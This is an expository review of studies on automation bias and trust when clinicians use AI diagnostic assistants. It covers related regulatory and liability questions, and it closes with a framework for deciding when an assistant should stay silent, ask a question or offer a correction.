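*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary references or neither. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the AI.

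Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 23 points.

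Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores. A physician in the other group who spotted every planted error and ignored the AI would still have lacked that help, and might have scored lower without being misled. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

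In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients who were suddenly struggling to breathe. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Compared with that baseline, it was 2.9 percentage points higher when they saw predictions from a standard model and 11.3 points lower when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

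This is stronger evidence of harm, because clinicians who ignored the biased model would have stayed at about 73%. It is also closer to the problem of incoherent estimates, because the clinicians were judging likelihoods. But the study reports diagnostic accuracy, which does not show how far each clinician's probabilities moved.

In both studies, the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong. The results therefore show how clinicians respond to a mistake, but not how much harm an assistant would do in practice, which also depends on how often it is wrong.

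### When a citation seems to support the answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used both reliance measures. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical texts and shows the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physicians recorded their own answer before seeing CORA's answer and its sources. They then judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

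Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. According to the paper's breakdown, CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, CORA must have given the same right answer as the physician, who changed it anyway.

The physicians' reliance depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported CORA's answer:

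| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians kept about two-thirds of their right answers overall, which does not suggest blind trust. But they kept only about one-third when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease and the right drug but did not establish that the answer was correct.

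Paying attention to the sources was still reasonable. Most of the physicians who rated each answer judged CORA right on 92.9% of questions where a source supported its answer and on 65.8% where none did. In the minority of cases where the sources were misleading, physicians had little else to warn them.

The self-reliance figures rest on only 48 decisions. The upper row has 23 of them, so its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%, but even 53% is well below the 92% in the row beneath. At the same error rates, researchers would need about 1,500 decisions to observe 100 in which the physician was right and the assistant wrong, and they would need more if the assistant were better.

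The study also does not prove that the sources caused physicians to defer to CORA, because the researchers did not randomly assign convincing and unconvincing sources. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have judged the sources more generously. Some wrong answers may also have been tempting for other reasons, such as physicians being unsure of their first choice. A trial could test this by randomly attaching good, irrelevant or no sources to right and wrong answers.

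The breakdown also implies that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians would therefore have done better by copying every answer than by using their own judgement, which made them right 82.6% of the time. If those figures held for an assistant's probability estimates, an advocate of correction could argue that doctors should defer more. The argument depends on the assistant being just as good on the hospital's own patients. It also leaves out unrecorded findings such as the swollen calf, because the physician and the AI have the same information in a multiple-choice question.

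### Whether explanations help

Showing doctors why an assistant reached its answer may not help them notice when its reasons are bad. Jabbour and colleagues showed half the clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with these explanations and 11.3 without them, a difference that chance could easily account for. Some of the explanations should have alerted clinicians to the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

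Explanations of this kind add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and only to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced those predictions.

An explanation in words may be easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a scan and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The wrong diagnoses were mistakes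 GPT-4 actually made, not errors the researchers planted.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

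Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the model's mistakes. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who read the reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of their advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when asked to reason step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was not significant when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every format, but that restriction also removed many of the cases in which the format could have mattered.

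The study did not record the radiologists' answers before they saw the AI's, so some of those who gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI would have chosen it anyway. Even so, the difference between the list and the other formats is large. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses, which fits what Redelmeier and colleagues found about unnamed diagnoses. An assistant that adjusts the listed probabilities to add up to 100% could reinforce this mistake by making the list look complete.

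The studies by Jabbour et al. and Spitzer et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because neither shows that adding an explanation to a single wrong answer makes clinicians much more likely to reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with written explanations. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations improved appropriate reliance overall by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

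### Making doctors think first

Another approach is to make people think for themselves before relying on the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only on request. The 199 participants were members of the public recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time.

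When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation followed it 64% of the time. With cognitive forcing, the rate was 48%. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but this closed less than half of the gap to the 49% who found it with no AI at all.

Forcing people to think first also did not make them more accurate overall. People answered 57% of questions correctly with forcing and 56% without it, which implies that those who had to think first did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a delay.

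People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worst at handling wrong advice when using the designs they liked and trusted most, so a hospital that chose software based on doctors' preferences might choose the least safe version. The forcing designs helped more when people enjoyed hard thinking. Delays would also add up to 20 minutes a day for a doctor who waited 30 seconds for each of 40 checks.

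In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's conclusions with the image, and the other recorded provisional answers first. Answering first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the task longer. Those who answered first rarely changed their provisional answers, found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

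Answering before they see the AI's answer seems to raise specialists' self-reliance and lower their AI reliance. The AI influences them less, but they get no better at judging when to follow it. That helps if the AI is poor and hurts if it is better than the specialist, as it was in this study. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to doctors' overall scores.

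An assistant that checks estimates for coherence has this protection built in, since the doctor always answers first. But every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong.

Warning doctors about a particular answer may work better than generally urging them to think. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two additions. One was a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests. The other was a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light and based on the average rating from three AI models from different families. As in the Pakistani trial of 2025, three of the six cases contained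 planted errors. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information, because three other models had in effect checked the answer. The trial tested both additions together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than the mistakes that models make on their own. If all four models used the same outdated figure about a test, the light would be green and the physician would have even less reason to doubt the answer.

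### Correct arithmetic, wrong sensitivity

None of these studies tested how doctors respond to a Bayes calculation that starts from a wrong number. The findings on citations suggest that such a calculation could persuade them, but this is an inference.

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of an embolism at 20% and orders a scan with a specificity of 80%. In published studies the scan detects 98% of clots, but this hospital's older scanner detects only 70%. The scan is negative, but the doctor knows the scanner misses small clots and lowers the estimate only to 10%. The assistant uses the published 98% and replies, "Of 1,000 such patients, 644 have a negative scan, and only 4 of those have an embolism. The chance is about 0.6%, not 10%."

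Each step of that calculation is correct, and the doctor can confirm it in a few seconds. But with this scanner, 60 of the 200 patients with a clot and 640 of the 800 without one have a negative scan. The true probability is 60 divided by 700, or 8.6%, so the doctor's 10% was nearly right. If the doctor stops testing below 5%, accepting the correction means sending home a patient with an 8.6% chance of having a clot.

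The calculation here is misleading in the same way as a cited passage that is about the right disease but does not prove the answer. Checking the arithmetic feels like checking the conclusion, even though the mistake is in one of the inputs. Natural frequencies may make the problem worse, because they make a calculation easier to follow even when its inputs are wrong.

A calculation may persuade doctors less than a citation would. The residents in Athens kept to their answers through a long discussion of the conjunction rule. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that when physicians trusted an AI's reasoning, the main source of their trust was its citing of guidelines or research in 44.9% of cases and its use of a clinical calculator in only 4.2%. That study had only three physicians, and the AI may not have needed a calculator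 often.

A wrong figure for sensitivity matters more after a negative scan, when it changes the answer from 8.6% to 0.6%. After a positive scan, the assistant would say 55% when the true figure was 47%, which would change treatment only if the treatment threshold lay between them. A wrong figure for specificity matters more after a positive scan. The assistant can therefore work out which input affects the answer most and draw the doctor's attention to it.

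For the negative scan, the assistant could say, "This assumes the scan detects 98% of clots. If it detects 70%, the chance of a clot is about 9%. Do you know how well your scanner performs?" The doctor then has a specific claim to check, and may know the answer better than the assistant. A reference for the 98% would be a weaker safeguard, because it could be genuine but describe a newer scanner. The physicians who used CORA were also least likely to defend a right answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

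## Trust, responsibility and the law

The doctor with the older scanner has caught the assistant using the wrong figure and may take its next correction less seriously. Trust here means a doctor's willingness to rely on the assistant, and it is warranted only if the assistant is usually right when the doctor relies on it. Many studies measure only how much doctors trust such software.

### After a disagreement

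People often abandon a good source of advice once they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, usually their own, and paid them for accuracy. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In a 2018 follow-up, the researchers found people much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The participants were not doctors, but the finding supports letting doctors edit a correction rather than only accept or reject it.

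Clinicians in intensive care seem to want the same freedom. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 of them to treat four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while thinking aloud. For three of the patients, an AI recommended how much intravenous fluid to give and what dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Some participants ignored the advice and some trusted it, but many followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiating.

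A doctor could negotiate over the probability of embolism in the same way, accepting that a positive result multiplies the odds by 4.5 but deciding that 35% was a fairer pre-test probability than 20%. The post-test probability would then be 71%. An assistant that displayed only "52.9%" would not let the doctor make this adjustment.

Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated it 0.83 points more useful when they saw which features of the patient had influenced its recommendation than when they saw the recommendation alone. Every participant saw the recommendation alone first, so familiarity may account for some of the increase. The researchers also could not tell whether the advice was right, and so whether the added confidence was justified, because old records do not show what would have happened to patients under a different treatment.

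Using AI may also lower a doctor's standing with colleagues. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues had 276 clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a physician and rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 for a physician who used no AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify a decision and 3.79 for one who relied on it as the main tool. A coherence check is a form of verification, so it should harm a doctor's reputation less than relying on AI as the main tool would. The harm would probably grow if colleagues saw every flag, which is a reason to show flags to the doctor first.

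### Trust and accuracy

Yan and colleagues compared physicians' trust in AI answers with the answers' accuracy. Three physicians ranked three AI models' answers to 315 exam-style cases by how willing they would be to adopt them, and the researchers counted a first-place ranking as trust. They called ranking a wrong answer first over-reliance, and ranking a right answer lower than first aversion. When the model GPT-o3 could use tools such as literature search, the physicians over-relied on 23.9% of its wrong answers and were averse to 4.6% of its right ones. Without tools, over-reliance was 27.4% and aversion was 52.9%. Visible tool use was therefore associated with much less aversion but only slightly less over-reliance.

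The ranking method distorts the figures for both over-reliance and aversion. Physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so if all three models were wrong, their choice counted as over-reliance even if they would have adopted none of the answers. If two models were right, physicians could rank only one of them first, and ranking the other lower counted as aversion. The first problem probably arose often, because even with tools GPT-o3 was right in only 34.9% of cases. Still, of the 154 answers from GPT-o3 with tools that physicians ranked first, 49 were wrong.

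Doctors will not easily learn from experience how far to trust an assistant's probabilities. Suppose the assistant correctly estimates a 52.9% chance of a clot, while the doctor estimates 85%. Of 100 such patients, about 53 will have a clot, and each of those cases will seem to support the doctor's estimate. Only a tally of outcomes can show which estimate is better. Among 20 such patients, about 11 clots would support the assistant's figure and about 17 the doctor's. But a doctor who knows about the swollen calf can see at once that a flag is mistaken. Doctors will therefore notice the assistant's mistakes more readily than its successes, unless the hospital keeps the tally and shows it to them.

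In a trial without that kind of feedback, doctors' trust went up. Everett and colleagues found that 99% of their volunteer doctors said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning after using one that critiqued their diagnoses, compared with 91% before. Among those who answered before the AI did, 97% said its recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, although consulting it had made some of their answers worse.

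### Who answers for the estimate

If a patient bleeds after taking a blood thinner for a clot that was never there, the doctor who prescribed it has to explain why. People can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they could understand the grounds for it and could have decided otherwise. A doctor who acts on the assistant's figure must therefore be able to see the pretest probability and the test accuracy behind it, and to change either one. If the assistant silently corrects the doctor's estimates, the doctor can't do this. A language model's own estimate may not meet the requirement either, because the explanation a model writes does not necessarily describe how it arrived at the number.

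The assistant should tell doctors when their estimates conflict, because they cannot reconsider a conflict they have not noticed. Some would have it leave the estimates alone because the doctor bears the responsibility, but the doctor owes that responsibility to the patient. If an obstetrician estimates 65% for a sequence of events when their estimates for the individual steps imply 42%, not mentioning the conflict gives them no more control over the decision.

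Doctors are responsible for mistakes that a competent colleague would have avoided, whether or not anyone warned them. But most of the specialists surveyed by Arkes and colleagues made the conjunction error, so a comparison with ordinary colleagues might excuse the obstetrician. It would less easily excuse a hospital whose software had detected the conflict but whose managers had chosen not to display it.

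That problem also affects research. A hospital that measures the effect of its flags by hiding some of them, as Penda Health did, will have a record of the warnings it withheld. It can defend withholding them while nobody knows whether the flags help patients, but that defence is much weaker when a conflict is as clear and dangerous as the obstetrician's.

### The FDA's guidance on decision support

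In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends partly on whether a health professional can check the software's reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The FDA's current guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final but not legally binding. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

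The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing the software's inputs, methods and validation in plain language and pointing out missing or unexpected data. They can do this in a sentence or two for a coherence flag, and almost as easily for a correction to 52.9%. An estimate from a language model is harder to review. The developer would have to describe the data and the clinical studies well enough for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

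Until this year, a correction also faced the difficulty that exempt software could offer only a list of recommendations, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the agency's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

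The same program remains a device if it predicts events in the next 24 hours. The FDA's reason is that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has moved this restriction from the third condition to the fourth but still has not defined "time critical". Decisions about a suspected embolism in an emergency department or a caesarean during labour could well qualify. The warnings that could do the most good may therefore come from software that the FDA regulates. Hospitals could still use it, but its maker would have to meet the device requirements.

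The FDA bases the restriction on automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. It cites only one source for this, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The reasoning fits a treatment recommendation better than a question such as "Did anything besides the result change your mind?", which a doctor can answer in seconds. But the restriction depends on the decision the software is meant to support, whatever form its output takes.

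The FDA's definition of automation bias also covers failing to act because the software gave no prompt. This is a risk for an assistant that usually defers. A doctor used to seeing flags may take the absence of one as approval, when the assistant may have judged the conflict between estimates harmless or failed to find one of them in the notes.

Software that changed 85% to 52.9% without telling the doctor would not qualify for the exemption, because a doctor cannot review the basis of a correction they have not seen. The guidance therefore does not need a special rule against silent changes.

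### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar aim but places the duty on product design. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

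A flag changes no figures, so the doctor has nothing to override and can dismiss it with one click. A visible correction complies with Article 14 if the doctor can restore the original figure and can tell what the new one means. A silent change does not comply, because doctors cannot reverse a change they don't know about. Article 14 does not require an assistant to report a conflict it detects.

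In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The trial in Pakistan gives some support to their doubts about awareness, because even physicians trained to critically evaluate AI output scored lower when the advice contained planted errors.

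None of this binds makers of medical devices yet. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were due to apply from August 2027, but an amending law of July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace the language model underlying an assistant, so whether the assistant stays exempt will largely depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

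The AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to these assistants. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry asked for medical devices to follow only their own sector's rules, but the negotiators refused. A separate European Commission proposal to simplify the device regulations would give the industry much of what it asked for. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the proposal in December.

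### A dismissed flag in court

Who pays when a patient is harmed depends on malpractice law, not on either set of rules. Experiments with members of the public suggest how jurors might view such cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. An assistant's corrections based on published test accuracy will often look like the standard choice, so a doctor who overrides one may be at greater risk of liability than a doctor who accepts it.

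Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested disagreement more directly in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain case, 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, 56% if there had been no AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were 79%, 65% and 64%. Disagreement from the AI therefore increased the share siding with the patient, but agreement did not clearly reduce it. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, that share fell from 73% to 49% in the brain case but changed little in the cancer case.

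These were individuals reading a short text. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and neither experiment involved a warning about incoherent estimates.

A stored flag could become evidence. In American malpractice cases, the patient's lawyers can usually obtain the relevant records, including electronic logs of what the doctor saw and when. A log showing that the doctor closed the embolism flag after two seconds would suggest that the doctor knew of the conflict and ignored it. It would not prove negligence, because the doctor may have had a good reason for the 85% estimate.

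Fear of the log could distort doctors' decisions. A doctor who has found a swollen calf might accept the software's estimate of 52.9% and withhold treatment because agreeing feels safer than overriding it. The researchers would then record a successful correction, and the hospital might mistake the doctor's agreement for trust.

A better remedy than deleting the flags is to let the doctor record a reason for dismissing one in a few words, such as "calf swollen, found after first estimate". The hospital needs the flags to find out whether the assistant works, and a missing log would look suspicious in court. The hospital should also keep the assistant's track record alongside the flag, so that a juror who sees one dismissed flag also learns if most of the assistant's flags could not have changed treatment, as in the earlier example of an assistant that flagged every conflict.

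### What the patient hears

Doctors also pass their estimates on to patients. Suppose the obstetrician tells the parents that waiting gives a 65% chance of a successful vaginal delivery. They agree to wait, but would have chosen a caesarean if the figure had been 42%. They have consented based on a figure that the doctor's own beliefs contradict.

British law entitles patients to information of this kind. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. In that case, which also involved a birth, an obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would become stuck. The judgment concerned an undisclosed risk, and a miscalculated one may raise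 different legal questions, but most parents would surely want to know that an estimate of 65% should have been 42%.

The assistant also cannot assume that the patient and the doctor have the same threshold. One couple might want a caesarean at anything below 80%, while another would wait at 30%. A conflict between the doctor's estimates can therefore change the patient's choice even when it doesn't change the doctor's plan, so the assistant has more reason to raise it before a conversation about consent.

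If the doctor resolves the conflict before talking to the patient, the patient needs the revised figure and some idea of how uncertain it is, but doesn't need to hear about the earlier mistake. If the patient has already chosen, the doctor should raise the decision again while there is still time to change it: "I told you the chance was about 65%. I've worked it through again, and I think it's nearer 42%. Does that change what you would like to do?" If the birth has already gone wrong, the doctor should still tell the parents that the figure was mistaken, because they relied on it.

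A doctor who can explain the conflict, such as one who raised an embolism estimate to 85% after finding a swollen calf, has no duty to tell the patient that a calculation without that finding gave 52.9%.

The assistant should leave these conversations to the doctor. A message sent directly to the patient might be wrong for the same reason as a false flag, and the FDA treats software that advises patients or their carers as a medical device. Patients may see the discrepancy anyway, since many can now read their notes online. A patient who sees "85%" beside "53%" with no explanation has good reason to worry, and the few words about the calf would explain why the numbers differ.

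## Choosing between silence, a question and a correction

An assistant that has found a conflict can weigh the good a message is likely to do against the harm it might cause. Let p be the chance that the doctor's pending decision is wrong, r the chance that a message puts a wrong decision right, and h the chance that it turns a right decision wrong. B is the benefit of repairing a wrong decision, H is the harm of spoiling a right one, and c is the cost of the doctor's attention, all in the same units. The assistant should speak if

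p·r·B − (1 − p)·h·H > c

Suppose, with invented values, that r is 0.4, h is 0.05, B and H are both 100, and c is 2. If p is 0.30, the expected benefit is 12 and the expected harm is 3.5. The net gain of 8.5 is more than the 2 units of attention, so the assistant should speak. If p is 0.05, the expected benefit is 2 and the expected harm is 4.75. The net gain is −2.75, so the assistant should stay silent even if speaking takes none of the doctor's attention. Speaking breaks even when p is about 0.16.

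The assistant can be certain that the doctor's estimates conflict even when p is small, for example when the doctor's figure and the coherent one are both above the treatment threshold.

### Estimating r, h and c

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who saw CORA's answers corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and overturned 23 of their 521 right ones, so r was 0.51 and h was 0.044. If B equals H and we ignore the demand on the doctor's attention, the break-even probability that the doctor is wrong, p, is h ÷ (r + h), or about 8%. An assistant with these rates should therefore speak even to a doctor who is right 90% of the time.

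That threshold is probably too low for a coherence checker. CORA showed its answer every time and usually agreed with physicians who were right, which kept h low, whereas a coherence checker responds only when it finds a conflict. When CORA disagreed with physicians who were right, they abandoned their answer 35% of the time. Counting only disagreements raises the break-even p to between 36% and 41%, depending on how often the physician and CORA gave different wrong answers. CORA's disagreements were still worth showing, because about 80% of the physicians' first answers in those cases were wrong. But CORA gave full answers rather than flags, and nobody has measured r or h for flags. Designers therefore need to measure p, r and h on the same set of cases.

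The value of r also varies from doctor to doctor. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that individual specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestions.

A study in Nigeria was much less encouraging. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. Physicians then examined the same patients and rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to follow those that brought their plans closer to the physicians'. If a message is as likely to make a right decision wrong as to make a wrong one right, the break-even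 p is 50%.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans, but academic doctors who read only the notes preferred them. A hospital that estimates r and h from notes alone may therefore be too optimistic.

Time is one measure of c. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that alerted radiologists in Germany only if they had called a mammogram normal and the software found it highly suspicious. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on highly suspicious scans and 30 seconds on scans the software had not classified. Some of the difference was probably because the suspicious scans were harder to read. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult.

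### Asking as a third option

The rule resembles one that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Asking helps less than acting if the user wants the appointment, but it is less of a nuisance if the user doesn't. LookOut therefore had two probability thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the upper one.

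The same reasoning applies when an assistant chooses between silence, a question and a correction. Suppose r is 0.3 and h is 0.01 for a question, and r is 0.5 and h is 0.10 for a correction. For both, B and H are 100 and c is 2. The table gives the net gain after subtracting for the attention required.

| Chance that the decision is wrong | Question | Correction | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.45 | −9 | Silence |
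| 20% | 3.2 | 0 | Question |
| 60% | 15.6 | 24 | Correction |

With these values, silence is best below about 10%, a question between 10% and 31%, and a correction above that.

Horvitz also explained why the thresholds should change with the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut let users set both thresholds, and a hospital could give doctors the same choice for low-risk conflicts.

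The timing of a message can matter as much as its content. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first published 1999) measures the value of an alert by what the user would lose by finding out later without it. Suppose a doctor will next review a patient in six hours, and each hour of delay does 1 unit of harm. An alert now would prevent 6 units of harm, but if the doctor is in the middle of a procedure, the interruption might cause 8. An alert in an hour would prevent 5 units and might cause only 2, so the assistant should wait.

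The table assumes that a question leads doctors to abandon fewer right decisions than a correction does, and designers should test this assumption. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases and advice from an imperfect AI. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw only a list of options to avoid. Always following that recommendation would have given the best choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a similar but better treatment.

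No form of advice differed significantly from no AI, for which the figure was 47.1%. The less prescriptive advice was not safer. The experiment did not test questions, so it does not show that they would be worse than corrections.

### Learning when to defer and when to advise

Designers can also train software on data to choose when to speak. In "learning to defer", software learns whether to use the AI's answer for each case or hand the case to a person. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, handing over the case together with the AI's advice. On 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI, the system with this option was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for radiologists who always saw the advice and 92.0% for the system without the third option.

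The best version did equally well when its only input was the condition being looked for, so it may mainly have learned which conditions the AI and the radiologists each judged best. A hospital could try the same approach by measuring r and h separately for each condition. However, the researchers had to combine the radiologists' readings into one imaginary reader, and 324 images is a small sample. The AI also decided many cases alone, unlike an assistant that only advises a doctor.

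Research on "learning to advise" is closer to the assistant's problem, because the person always makes the decision. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which people made better decisions with software that gave advice only when the advice was likely to help than with software that always gave advice.

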